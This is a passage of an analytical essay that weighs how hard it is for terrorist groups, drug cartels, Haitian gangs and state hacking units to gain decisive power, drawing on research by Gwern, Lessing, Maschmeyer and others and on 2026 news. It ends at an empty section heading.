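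Al-Qaeda's leaders seem not to have prepared for this. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones note that, apart from arranging their own escape, they did little to move the training camps or other important assets out of reach. They suggest that secrecy was part of the reason, because people cut off from the outside world get poor information about how an enemy will react. By the standard set out earlier, al-Qaeda's plan was inadequate, since competent planners could have foreseen an invasion. Its failure therefore doesn't refute the low-bar claim, but it suggests that adequate plans are hard to make in hiding.

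Some analysts think bin Laden wanted a war that would exhaust the United States. The essayist Gwern estimates in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that an operation costing one or two million dollars led the United States to spend trillions. Exhausting an enemy brings a group closer to power only if the group can take over what the enemy gives up, and al-Qaeda couldn't. Its popularity in the Muslim world fell after 2001, and its supporters drifted towards local insurgencies and organised crime.

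The first American air strikes on Islamic State came in August 2014, about two months after it captured Mosul. That September the United States assembled a coalition that eventually included more than 80 states and international organisations. Iraqi troops and Kurdish-led forces in Syria did most of the fighting on the ground, supported by the coalition's aircraft, intelligence and training. They needed four and a half years to retake all the territory Islamic State had held. Many of the member governments distrusted one another, and several were on opposite sides of the Syrian civil war, but all of them opposed a caliphate.

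When an attack gives anyone more power, it is usually the government. The classic example, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, is the Reichstag fire of 1933, which the Nazis, already in office, used to remove the limits on their authority.

### Did they want power?

If terrorists don't really want what they claim to want, their failures are weak evidence of how hard it is to get. Gwern argues that killing cannot be their main aim, because they are so inefficient at it. Most attacks kill nobody, and in a database of more than 19,000 incidents between 1968 and 2004, only about 35% injured anyone. Individuals with no organisation and little preparation have often killed more people than groups that planned for years. Gwern suggests that terrorists prefer dramatic plots that are exciting to discuss with friends, and reject patient work that would be deadlier but dull and lonely.

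The argument explains rank-and-file members better than leaders. Gwern reasons that because nearly every group makes the same mistakes, the explanation must be something they all share. But they also share the trade-off between secrecy and control, which would produce clumsy attacks even in a group whose members cared only about the cause. Some groups also limited the killing on purpose. The leaders of the Islamic State of Iraq repeatedly warned that too much violence would damage them politically. A lower death toll is weak evidence that a group did not want to govern, and it could even be a sign that its leaders were thinking about how to rule.

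In the abstract of *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, reproduced in *John Mueller and Mark Stewart on the Risks of Terrorism* (Schneier 2018), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculate that Islamist extremists have killed about six people a year in the United States since the attacks of 2001, far fewer than drown in bathtubs. They reject the explanation that counterterrorism has kept the number down, and argue that terrorism is rare outside war zones largely because terrorists "don't exist there".

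The record of foiled plots conflicts with the view that terrorists are scarce. In 2006 the head of the British Security Service said the authorities knew of nearly thirty plots, many with links to al-Qaeda in Pakistan. Both accounts may be partly right, since thirty plots is still very few for a country of 60 million people, and many of the plotters were amateurs. But scarcity cannot explain failure in the war zones, where Islamic State had tens of thousands of fighters in 2014 and still lost.

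Kallenborn and Ackerman disagree with Gwern about motive. They think that some terrorists have sincerely wanted to destroy civilisation, but that their ambition has "vastly outweighed their capability". They consider it almost certain that, among eight billion people, a few want to end the world. But an individual can do much less than a group, and a group needs an ideology that persuades all its members to accept the same extreme goal. They identify three kinds of ideology that might do this: a belief that the world must burn so that a better one can follow, an environmentalism that regards humanity as a disease, and a moral theory on which ending all life would end all suffering. They know of no group that has adopted the third.

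They are writing mainly about extinction, not rule. In a short passage on world government, they add that many people in history have wanted to dominate others on a mass scale, so counting a permanent world tyranny as a catastrophe would widen the set of possible perpetrators. They think it overwhelmingly likely that Hitler and Stalin would have sought control of the whole globe if they had had the means. On this view, people lack the means to rule the world, and the wish to do so appears whenever someone has them. Grace's point that people may not want world power because of what they would have to give up for it fits the same evidence, so the two accounts are hard to tell apart by looking at what people have tried.

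Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of the disagreement. Its leader wanted an apocalypse, and it had more money than most terrorist groups, several years to work and little interference from the police, but its deadliest attack killed 13 people. Gwern could reply that its taste for exotic weapons, including the earthquake device, is what one would expect from people pursuing a fantasy together. Kallenborn and Ackerman's explanation needs fewer assumptions, because a group that wanted to start a world war had no use for simpler attacks that could not start one. Aum's case suggests that money and sincere ambition together are not enough. It is weaker evidence on whether institutions are weak, since Japan's police did not stop the cult until after the subway attack.

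At most one of the three groups, Islamic State, clearly tried to gain decisive power. It wanted universal rule and spent its income on conquering and governing territory. Al-Qaeda mostly tried to coerce the United States into leaving the Muslim world, and Aum hoped that other people's armies would carry out the destruction.

### Where they stand in 2026

Both jihadist organisations have survived but are more scattered. In August 2026 a senior UN counterterrorism official told the Security Council that military pressure had disrupted Islamic State's leadership and reduced its ability to direct operations centrally. According to Anadolu's *UN warns ISIS remains 'resilient,' adapting to new technologies*, she considers the group heavily constrained in Iraq, while several affiliates in the Sahel and around Lake Chad are growing stronger. The closure of al-Hol, a camp in northern Syria, in February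 left the whereabouts of thousands of people unclear. Massoud (2026), in *ISIS remains serious threat despite years of global counterterrorism, UN warns*, writes that the group has adapted by relying on its regional affiliates.

The UN monitoring team's report of 10 August, which covers mid-December to early June, found the overall threat from Islamic State and al-Qaeda roughly steady. BolNews' *UN Report* summarises the team's finding that Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan is rebuilding and can carry out occasional large attacks. In February it killed 32 people at a mosque in Islamabad. Al-Qaeda's South Asian affiliate has rebuilt its finances and supply lines, according to Business Today's *UN links Delhi's Red Fort blast*, and works in small scattered cells that the security services find harder to track. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones expected loose structures like these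 to make large, coordinated operations harder.

The largest gains have come in Mali. In April 2026 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, joined Tuareg separatists in an offensive that retook the northern town of Kidal, while a suicide bomber killed the defence minister in the garrison town of Kati. JNIM paid for part of the campaign with a ransom of about $50 million that it had collected for a hostage in 2025. The ransom was larger than al-Qaeda's estimated annual spending before September 2001, and JNIM used it to fight for control of one poor country, whose government had sent French troops home in 2022. The offensive also led to fighting between JNIM and a rival armed group.

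## Why do drug cartels and gangs not replace the governments they corrupt?

Mexico's drug cartels have several times as many members as Islamic State had fighters in 2014, and the richest earn far more than the ransom that helped pay for JNIM's offensive in Mali. Islamic State and JNIM used their money and fighters to try to govern, but no cartel has tried to become the government of Mexico. The cartels bribe or threaten police commanders, mayors and judges, and mostly leave them in office. This supports the high-bar claim if the cartels hold back because they know they would lose, but it is poor evidence of how hard it would be to take power if they have no wish to rule.

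### How large are Mexico's cartels?

*Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of Mexican cartel membership, between 160,000 and 185,000 people in 2022, and most likely 175,000. At that size, the cartels together would be the country's fifth-largest employer.

Nobody can count cartel members directly, so the three researchers estimated their number from the cartels' losses. Their model follows 150 cartels week by week. Each cartel recruits in proportion to its size and loses members through arrests, killings by rivals, and the infighting and desertion common in large groups. To estimate the losses, they used official figures on murders, missing people and imprisonments, and assumed that cartel members made up 10% of the dead and missing and 5% of the newly imprisoned. They then looked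 for the starting size and recruitment rate that best reproduced those losses. The best fit put total membership at 115,000 in 2012 and 175,000 ten years later. They estimated that in 2021 the cartels lost about 12,200 people to killings and arrests and recruited 19,300.

Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, objects that losses cannot reveal size. If one ignores desertion, the yearly change in total membership is

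Δ*C* = *ρC* − *η* − *V*

where *C* is the number of members, *ρ* the recruitment rate, *η* the number arrested and *V* the number killed. Someone who knows the losses and the growth can work out *ρC*, the number of recruits, but cannot split it into its two parts. A thousand recruits could be 1% of 100,000 members or 2% of 50,000. Rojas adds that the 10% and 5% are guesses. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues did vary both, but only within narrow limits, so their range understates the uncertainty.

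In July 2023 the head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration told Congress that the two largest cartels, Sinaloa and Jalisco New Generation, had about 45,000 members and associates worldwide. This gives some support to the model's estimate of about 47,000 for the two. But the agency considered Sinaloa the larger cartel, while the model estimates that Jalisco is twice Sinaloa's size, so the totals may be close only by chance.

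Mexico's army, navy and air force had roughly 216,000 active members in 2022, and its National Guard, a militarised police force, had more than 100,000. If the estimate is right, the cartels together had about four-fifths as many people as the armed forces, and Jalisco alone had about a seventh. Many of those people were lookouts, drivers and dealers, and the cartels had no fighter aircraft or warships and were fighting one another. Still, Jalisco's 31,000 members would place it among the largest groups in the RAND data, which were the most likely to win, so a shortage of people does not explain why it has never tried to replace the government.

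### Why bribery can pay better than government

The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) gives the standard account of how a bandit becomes a ruler. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take anything he leaves, and his victims stop planting crops they expect to lose. A bandit strong enough to keep others out does better by settling down and taking only a share each year, so that people keep working. He also gains by spending some of the money on order and roads, because he gets a share of the extra output. Olson called him a stationary bandit and thought many governments had begun this way.

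Mexican cartels work in a country that already has a state, which taxes the population and pays for ports, highways, courts and a currency. The cartels use all of these and pay for very little, so they have less reason to become a government than Olson's bandit, who settles where nobody else keeps order. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues report that Pemex, the state oil company, puts its losses from cartel fuel theft at $1.6 billion a year. The cartels can steal that fuel only because someone else drills the wells and keeps the pipelines full.

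Bribing a government can be more profitable for a cartel than replacing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cartel could earn $1 billion a year from drugs in one province if nobody interfered. Strict policing would reduce that by $400 million. If the cartel instead pays $100 million in bribes and the police seize only $100 million worth of drugs, it keeps $800 million.

Now suppose the cartel overthrows the provincial government. It can collect $2 billion in taxes, but it has to spend $1.8 billion on teachers, judges, police and an army big enough to keep the federal government out. Other countries start searching everything that leaves the province, which halves the cartel's drug income to $500 million. It now makes $700 million, less than it made by bribing officials, even before the cost of the war.

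The risk of losing makes seizing power even less attractive. Suppose the cartel has a one-in-four chance of winning, the rate among groups in the RAND data that fought an insurgency, and loses its whole business if it fails. Ruling would then have to bring in more than $3.2 billion a year, four times the present profit, for the attempt to pay off on average.

The numbers in the example would be different if officials took bribes without providing protection, or if the local economy were so poor that the cartel could take little from it. They also apply only to a group whose sole goal is money. Ruling is unprofitable in the example largely because others resist, so the cartel has to maintain an army and faces searches at foreign borders. A profit-seeking group may therefore show no ambition to rule partly because it expects others to fight back.

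### Fighting the state without trying to defeat it

Some cartels do fight the state, and kill as many people as a civil war would. In *Logics of Violence in Criminal War* (2015), the political scientist Benjamin Lessing distinguishes wars of conquest from what he calls wars of constraint. Rebels fight a state, and cartels fight one another, to take territory and resources. But cartels fight the state only to change how it behaves. Decisive victory is central to most models of civil war, but in a war of constraint it is "impossible or undesirable".

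Cartels usually hide from the state, because attacking it tends to bring more repression. In *Logics of Violence in Cartel–State Conflict* (2017), Lessing describes two ways in which violence can still benefit them. In violent corruption, a cartel threatens police and other enforcers so that they accept smaller bribes to look away. In violent lobbying, it terrorises national leaders to make them change the law.

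Traffickers can use threats to lower the bribes they pay, and a crackdown makes those threats more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest officer could cost a trafficker $100,000 by seizing a shipment, and that the two usually settle on a bribe of half that. A credible threat to kill the officer makes refusing the bribe more dangerous and might cut it by a third, saving the trafficker about $17,000. If a crackdown triples the losses the officer can inflict, the bribe rises to $150,000 and the same threat saves $50,000, three times as much.

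Lessing uses the same logic in the formal model in *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (2013) to explain why cartel-state violence rose ninefold in Mexico over about six years of crackdowns but fell by two-thirds in Brazil. In his account, crackdowns provoke cartel violence when corruption is common and the state hits violent and quiet traffickers equally hard. If the state saves its harshest measures for traffickers who use violence, hiding becomes the better choice.

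Lessing's account does not fully settle whether cartels want to govern, because a cartel that wanted to govern but knew it would lose would also limit itself to bribes and threats. Cases in which traffickers had an unusual opportunity to take power are more informative.

### Escobar's victory over extradition

Pablo Escobar, who led the Medellín cartel, won a seat as an alternate member of Colombia's Congress in 1982. The justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, exposed his drug business, and in April 1984 gunmen working for the cartel murdered Lara Bonilla. The government then prepared to send traffickers to the United States for trial, which they feared far more than trial in Colombia. Within weeks the leading traffickers met a former president in Panama and offered to leave the drug business if the government gave up extradition, but the government refused.

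In 1989 the Medellín cartel had the leading presidential candidate, Luis Carlos Galán, murdered, and a bomb on an airliner killed all 107 people aboard. The next year the cartel began kidnapping journalists and relatives of politicians. On 19 June 1991, the assembly that was writing a new constitution voted by 51 to 13 to ban the extradition of Colombians by birth. Pablo Escobar, the cartel's leader, surrendered that day and moved into a prison whose site and guards he had helped to choose.

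The vote probably had other causes besides the violence. Many Colombians opposed extradition as an insult to national sovereignty, and the Supreme Court had already struck down the law that approved the treaty with the United States. The traffickers also bribed delegates, according to reports at the time. President César Gaviria had by then promised that traffickers who surrendered and confessed would stand trial at home. Even so, a criminal group helped put a clause into the constitution of a country of more than 30 million people, which is strong evidence that institutions can be weak.

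Escobar's case is much weaker evidence for the low-bar claim. He won a promise that had value only while a Colombian government existed to keep it. This fits the pattern among terrorist groups, whose narrow demands succeed more often than their broad ones.

Escobar's victory is also rare, and Lessing's theory may explain why. A change in the law protects every trafficker, including those who did none of the fighting, so each would prefer the others to take the risk. The Colombian traffickers had begun in a joint organisation for mutual protection. Traffickers in Mexico and Rio de Janeiro were fighting each other for territory, and Lessing finds that violent lobbying was less common there.

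Escobar's gains didn't last. He walked out of his prison in July 1992 when the government tried to move him. A special police unit hunted him with American help, while the rival Cali cartel and some of his former associates attacked his relatives, lawyers and property. The police killed him in December 1993, and Colombia restored extradition four years later.

### Bolivia, where traffickers helped to buy a government

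In July 1980, General Luis García Meza seized power in Bolivia to stop Hernán Siles Zuazo from becoming president after he won the most votes in that year's election. Cocaine traffickers helped pay for the coup, and Bolivians still call it the cocaine coup. The most important of these traffickers, Roberto Suárez, was a cousin of Colonel Luis Arce Gómez, who became interior minister and so took charge of the police. By most accounts, the new government suppressed small dealers and protected the traffickers who had paid it.

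The Bolivian coup disproves the strongest form of the motive explanation, that traffickers never want control of a state. They will help to install a government if it is easy enough, and in Bolivia it was easy because army officers already commanded the troops. The traffickers did not govern, though. They paid the country's rulers for protection instead of buying it from one policeman at a time. The coup does not show whether outsiders could have done the same without the officers.

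Controlling a government worked out worse for traffickers than bribing one. The United States suspended aid to Bolivia and withdrew its ambassador. García Meza's fellow officers forced him out in August 1981, just over a year after the coup, and civilian rule returned in 1982. Bolivia later handed Arce Gómez to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 30 years in prison. Officials whom cartels quietly bribed elsewhere seldom attracted so much attention.

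### Haiti, where gangs hold much of the capital

If cartels and gangs leave governments in place because they need a functioning state to exploit, they should start to govern where the state has nearly collapsed. Haiti is a test case. After assassins killed President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021, gangs seized an estimated 80–90% of Port-au-Prince, the capital, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) in *Letter dated 14 January 2026 from the Secretary-General*. UNODC judges that the gangs have better weapons than the national police.

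In early 2024 most of Haiti's main gangs formed a coalition, Viv Ansanm, which attacked police stations, prisons and the international airport at about the same time. The prime minister, Ariel Henry, was abroad and could not get back. He announced that he would resign, as the coalition's spokesman Jimmy Cherizier had demanded. The gangs had forced him out, but a council of politicians and civil society figures took his place.

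Since then the gangs have become partly like Olson's stationary bandit. UNODC describes a change from opportunistic robbery to organised control of territory. Gangs run illegal checkpoints on four national highways, charge businesses and drivers, and decide who may move through their areas. But they supply few of the public goods that Olson expected a stationary bandit to provide, perhaps because no gang can count on holding its territory for long. In late 2025, for example, two gangs fought over a single profitable roadblock.

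Cartels and gangs still depend on an economy that other people run. In Haiti, gangs turned to kidnapping when security forces broke up checkpoints, according to Infobae's *El informe de la ONU sobre Haití* (2026), which summarises a UN panel's findings. In some cases, kidnappers took victims' relatives to bank branches in Carrefour, where the police seldom operate, to withdraw the ransom. The gangs therefore had good reason to let Carrefour's banks stay open.

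Some gang leaders do have political ambitions. On 1 January 2025 Cherizier announced that Viv Ansanm intended to "become a political force", but UNODC found no broad public support for this. Gangs have since tried to interfere in preparations for an election and have killed residents who spoke out about it, as Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU* (2026) reports. Other leaders may have little need for office. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, says gang leaders have ties to a handful of powerful people who use them for their own ends, according to Infobae's *La violencia criminal en Haití deja ya unos 5.700 muertos en 2026* (2026).

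Division has probably held Haiti's gangs back more than lack of ambition has. They combine against the police and foreign troops because every gang gains if the state stays out. But to govern the country, they would also have to agree on how to divide the revenue, where one gang's gain is another's loss. They are already fighting over this. BINUH (2026), the UN's political office in Haiti, reports that at least 613 people died between March and July 2026, mostly in clashes between gangs, and describes the gangs' coalition as weakening.

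Outside forces have also intervened. In 2025 the UN Security Council authorised a larger international force, the Gang Suppression Force, which began deploying in 2026. More than 2,000 Salvadoran soldiers now operate in Haiti's capital under separate command. In April 2026 Haitian police claimed to control 72% of the city, according to Africanews' *Haitian PM says gang suppression force is making an impact in Port-Au-Prince* (2026). That figure looks optimistic. In July the United Nations (2026) called the state's gains "partial and fragile", and gang members later drifted back into districts security forces had cleared. In November the UN human rights office said that armed groups still controlled large areas of the capital, as The Rio Times' *Haiti Security and Crime Explained 2026* reports.

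The stalemate is killing thousands of people a year, according to UN figures, although those for 2026 conflict. BINUH counted more than 5,915 people killed in 2025. The human rights office counted 4,595 from January to October 2026, but in early October Türk had already put that year's toll at about 5,700.

Haiti is probably the best of these cases for the high-bar claim. The gangs faced one of the weakest states in the world, had better weapons than its police, and had at least one leader who openly sought political power. After more than two years, they have neither governed the country nor held their coalition together. A low-bar advocate can fairly answer that the gangs had no adequate plan and were badly coordinated, but the main difficulty is then keeping the victors united rather than defeating the state.

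### Mexico in late 2026

President Claudia Sheinbaum, who took office in October 2024, has replaced her predecessor's policy of avoiding direct confrontation with a campaign of arrests. President Trump has pressed hard for the campaign, and American intelligence has supported it. Losing leaders has affected the two largest cartels very differently.

The Sinaloa cartel is a confederation of criminal groups. In July 2024 the sons of one founder, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, kidnapped another, Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, and flew him to the United States, where police arrested him. The two factions have been at war ever since, according to ETV Bharat's *Mexico's Most Powerful Cartels Adapt* (2026). About 23% of Mexico's troops are now in the state of Sinaloa. Security forces have arrested hundreds of people from both sides, but a citizens' security group there says the factions have replaced them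 by recruiting ever younger people. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues had identified the same process.

Jalisco has a clearer chain of command, and it held together after Mexican soldiers killed its founder, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, or "El Mencho", on 22 February 2026. Cartel members blocked roads and burned vehicles and businesses, and the violence spread across 20 states and left more than 70 people dead. It ended within days, and the cartel returned to business under El Mencho's stepson instead of using its reach to challenge the government. Lessing's theory would predict this, although the cartel may also have stopped because it could not sustain the fight.

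UA.News' *OSAC sees no large-scale CJNG breakup after El Mencho's death* reports that, according to an American security advisory council, the Jalisco cartel's daily operations no longer depended on El Mencho even before he died. The council noted that the cartel had launched no large offensive since February, which may be a sign of weakness.

By November the authorities had arrested at least 13 of the cartel's senior figures in Jalisco alone. In Récord's *Tras la muerte de 'El Mencho' suman 13 mandos del CJNG detenidos* (2026), the analyst David Saucedo suspects that some of these arrests suit the new leader, who may be letting the police remove people loyal to his stepfather. The authorities have not confirmed any internal dispute. If Saucedo is right, the cartel is using the state to carry out a purge that would otherwise have meant a war among its own members.

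Reported murders in both Jalisco and Michoacán were about 40% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues had forecast in 2023 that killings would rise by 2027 even if arrests doubled. The fall counts against that forecast, but not conclusively, because their measure of deaths included missing people, and disappearances have not declined. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies organised crime at the Brookings Institution, says the government has also failed to regain territory from the cartels or to break their hold over businesses and politicians.

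In November 2026 Mexican forces captured Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, "El Chapo Isidro", who controlled much of northern Sinaloa. The violence around his arrest killed 11 people, according to Global News' *Violence erupts in northern Mexico after capture of cartel leader* (2026). He was known for his skill in corrupting local officials, and a Sinaloa journalist thinks his arrest could produce evidence of politicians' links to the cartel. The United States has already accused ruling-party officials in the state of such links and called for their arrest, but President Sheinbaum has refused.

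## Why has state hacking brought secrets, money and disruption but not control?

State hacking units have entered far more government offices than any cartel, by breaking into computers rather than bribing staff. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022) reports that the update gave them access to 18,000 organisations, of which they exploited more than a hundred. Several of those were US government departments. The Russians read the departments' correspondence for months, but no department took instructions from Moscow.

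State hacking units also avoid much of the trade-off between secrecy and control over members that hampers terrorist groups. Their members are salaried officials who can meet in an office, keep records and report to a superior, because they have to hide from their victims but not from their own police. If weak institutions were enough to give a competent adversary control over its targets, state hackers should have been among the first to gain it.

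### Breaking in and giving orders

An intruder who controls a ministry's network can read its files, change its records and send messages in the minister's name. To govern this way, the intruder would need officials to keep following those messages even after phoning the minister to check them.

Hackers can also lose their access, because it depends on a flaw that the system's owner hasn't noticed. An owner who notices can delete the malicious code and repair the flaw. As the Blavatnik School of Government explains, security companies commonly publish the repair for everyone to use. The hackers may then lose access to their other victims too, except those who are slow to install it.

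Most effects of state hacking don't last either. In June 2017 Russia's NotPetya malware wiped computers at Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Its chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. But reinstalling software doesn't undo the theft of secrets or money, which are what state hackers have obtained most reliably.

Ukraine's presidential election of May 2014 shows that controlling a network gives attackers little power when people have other sources of information. Hackers disabled computers at the Central Election Commission and, according to Ukrainian officials, planted a false results page showing the far-right candidate Dmytro Yarosh winning with 37% of the vote. Specialists removed the page before it appeared, but Russian state television broadcast the figures anyway. Yarosh had won less than 1%, and nobody treated him as the next president.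 Even if the page had appeared, it would probably have made little difference, because election officials still had the paper ballots.

### The subversive trilemma

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer argued that hacking has more in common with spying and sabotage than with war. Hackers, like spies, secretly exploit weak points in a system and turn it against its owner. This is cheaper and less risky than fighting, but it takes a lot of work, because hackers have to find a weak point in a system other people designed, exploit it and extend their access unnoticed, and keep that access until they can produce the effect they want.

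Maschmeyer argues that this work limits speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity combines how severely each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control covers both the captured system and the consequences of interfering with it. A gain in one tends to reduce the others, and no operation can maximise more than two:

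- A fast and intense operation is likely to fail or get out of hand, because the hackers have had little time to learn how the target works.
- An intense and well-controlled operation takes years. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, took about five years to develop, and a Belarusian company still discovered it in 2010 after it had spread far beyond the plant.
- A fast and well-controlled operation has to avoid the most important targets, so it achieves little.

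The more organisations hackers enter, the harder it is for them to stay hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance of noticing them in any month. With ten victims, they have about a 30% chance of staying hidden for a year (0.99 to the power of 120). With a hundred victims, the chance is about six in a million. Real victims vary much more than this. The SolarWinds hackers stayed hidden for about nine months, but in most of the 18,000 networks they did nothing that anyone could have noticed. An adversary trying to run a country through its computers would have to be active in thousands of networks at once.

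Healey objects that generals face the same trade-offs. American bomber commanders in the Second World War, for example, also had to balance speed, scale and control. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that a bomb is just as destructive when the enemy knows it is coming, and it doesn't need the enemy's equipment to work. I find the reply convincing because an army can occupy a city even when every resident knows it is there, while hackers usually lose a network once its owners discover them.

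### Five operations against Ukraine

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations that investigators attribute to Russia. Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, carried out at least four of them. Conditions favoured the hackers because many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and Sandworm had years to practise.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
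|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, May 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored backups |
| Power grid, December 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost electricity | Staff switched to manual control within six hours |
| Power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost electricity | Staff switched to manual control within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Very little, and it reached 65 countries |
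| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims | The hackers restricted its spread |

The first attack on Ukraine's grid began when someone at an energy company opened an attachment to an email about the country's railways. The hackers needed five more months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn to operate them. They then disconnected about thirty substations, flooded the companies' telephone lines with calls and wiped their computers. The outage cut Ukraine's electricity consumption that day by about 0.015%. All the companies had found signs of the intrusion months earlier and failed to act, which is good evidence of weak institutions. Even so, their staff ended the blackout the same day.

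For the second attack, Sandworm wrote more ambitious code that could have damaged equipment and caused blackouts lasting days. The code failed partly because the hackers had not allowed for the grid's equipment reversing network addresses when it carried out commands.

Of the five operations, only NotPetya had an effect on the balance of power that Maschmeyer could measure. Sandworm broke into the small firm behind M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and hid its code in an automatic update. The code spread by itself between computers and destroyed their data. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because no decryption key existed. The attack cost Ukraine about 0.5% of its 2017 GDP, or roughly $550 million. An American government estimate put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The two figures measure different things, but most of the harm probably fell outside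 Ukraine, the country Russia was trying to weaken.

The victims included Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. The United States imposed sanctions and later indicted six Russian officers. Ukraine did not turn back towards Moscow, and its association agreement with the European Union came fully into force that September.

For BadRabbit, Sandworm reused much of NotPetya's code but made it spread only when people clicked on a fake software update. Maschmeyer argues that this gave the hackers more control but made the attack less intense. The case fits his theory less well than he suggests, because about 65% of the victims were in Russia.

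Five operations, mostly by one unit, cannot establish a general rule. The 31 months for the second grid attack also include the 19 months Sandworm spent preparing the first. Without them, the second, more ambitious attack took only 12 months, so experience may ease the trade-offs for a patient adversary. Healey adds that studying operations one by one can miss their combined effect, and that attacks reaching thousands of victims through a single supplier should be a separate category. Maschmeyer answers that a large attack is not necessarily useful. He asks what Russia would gain by shutting down the internet, since this could hurt Russia about as much as its rivals.

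*A new and better quiet option?* (Maschmeyer, 2023) distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulating a government, eroding its strength and overthrowing it. Maschmeyer concludes that hacking can only erode a government's strength. According to a review in Lawfare, his later book finds that hacking is often less effective than older methods of subversion and sometimes more likely to escalate a conflict. In 2014 Russia took Crimea, its greatest gain in Ukraine in those years, using local proxies, unmarked troops and a hurried referendum. Maschmeyer found no evidence that hackers contributed.

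### Did hacking change the fighting?

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, tested whether cyber attacks made the other side fight less over the following days. For Ukraine, they collected data on 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 violent events from 2013 to 2016, using only events reported by more than one source. Most of the cyber attacks were simple, such as flooding a website with requests until it stopped working.

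For each day, they counted violent attacks by government forces, violent attacks by pro-Russian rebels, and the cyber attacks of each side's hackers. Then they fitted a model that predicts each count from all four counts on earlier days:

*Y*ₜ = *B*₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *B*ₚ*Y*ₜ₋ₚ + *GX*ₜ + *μ*₀ + *μ*₁*t* + *e*ₜ

Here *Y*ₜ is the set of four counts on day *t*, and the *B* terms measure how strongly each count depends on the counts from the previous *p* days. *X*ₜ marks elections, ceasefires and holidays, *μ*₀ + *μ*₁*t* allows for a steady trend, and *e*ₜ is the part the model cannot predict. If hacking coerced the enemy, one side's violence would tend to fall after a burst of cyber attacks by the other.

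The two armies clearly responded to each other. After a surge in rebel attacks, government violence rose and peaked about two days later. Over 30 days, shocks in rebel attacks accounted for 7% of the variation in government violence, and shocks in government attacks accounted for 12% of the variation in rebel violence. Cyber attacks by either side accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in the other's violence. The rival hackers did not respond to each other either. Kostyuk and Zhukov got the same results when they used only Russian or only Ukrainian news reports, and when they analysed purely disruptive attacks separately. Results were similar for the war in Syria, which had 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence.

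This method can detect only effects that appear within days and are large enough to change national totals. It could easily miss a single well-placed intrusion, or intelligence that helped one side over several months, such as the locations that malicious code collected from the phones of Ukrainian artillery troops. The result is therefore strong evidence that frequent, low-level attacks do not coerce, but weak evidence about rare and sophisticated ones.

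Kostyuk and Zhukov also interviewed 14 participants and experts to find out why hacking had achieved so little. Ukraine's security service had little money for cyber operations, and a volunteer leader could not get it to cooperate, even though he said he gave it intelligence from hacked cameras. These problems don't explain why Russian hacking achieved little, since Russia had more resources and close ties to its hackers. Some interviewees thought Russia had not really tried, because Ukrainian networks used Russian equipment that it could already monitor, and an attack might have cut off that intelligence.

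### Viasat and hidden access in America

Russia had much less reason to hold back when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. About an hour before the invasion, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used, run by the American company Viasat. The attack also cut off remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Healey points out that Viasat and NotPetya, the most successful operations in Maschmeyer's work, both hit many victims at once.

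According to a December 2022 Carnegie Endowment analysis, the Viasat attack plausibly weakened Ukraine's front-line communications, but this is unconfirmed. According to the same analysis, ordinary jamming gave Russian forces an edge in the battle for Kyiv, and Russian cyber attacks did negligible damage after the opening phase of the war.

Hackers have caused more serious disruption since then. In December 2023 they shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers. They had been inside its network since at least May, and the company took about a week to restore service. Ukraine's Security Service says it has neutralised more than 14,000 large cyber attacks since the invasion, RBC-Ukraine reports, though outsiders cannot easily check the figure. Russian missiles and drones did far more damage to the power grid than Sandworm had, repeatedly leaving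 millions of people without electricity, but they did not bring down the government in Kyiv.

CSIS's *Securing the Digital and Orbital Frontiers in Ukraine* takes cyberattacks more seriously. It describes attacks on critical infrastructure as part of a strategy of graduated pressure, and warns that they could undermine peace negotiations even if they don't restart the fighting. If this is right, hacking can help coerce a government, but that government stays in office.

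Hidden access to American infrastructure is the best evidence that hackers have unused power. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. It had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The Blavatnik School of Government reports an American assessment that China is unlikely to launch such an attack outside a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan. An attack that delayed American ships and aircraft could affect the outcome of a war over the island, but it would bring China no closer to governing the United States.

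### Inability or restraint?

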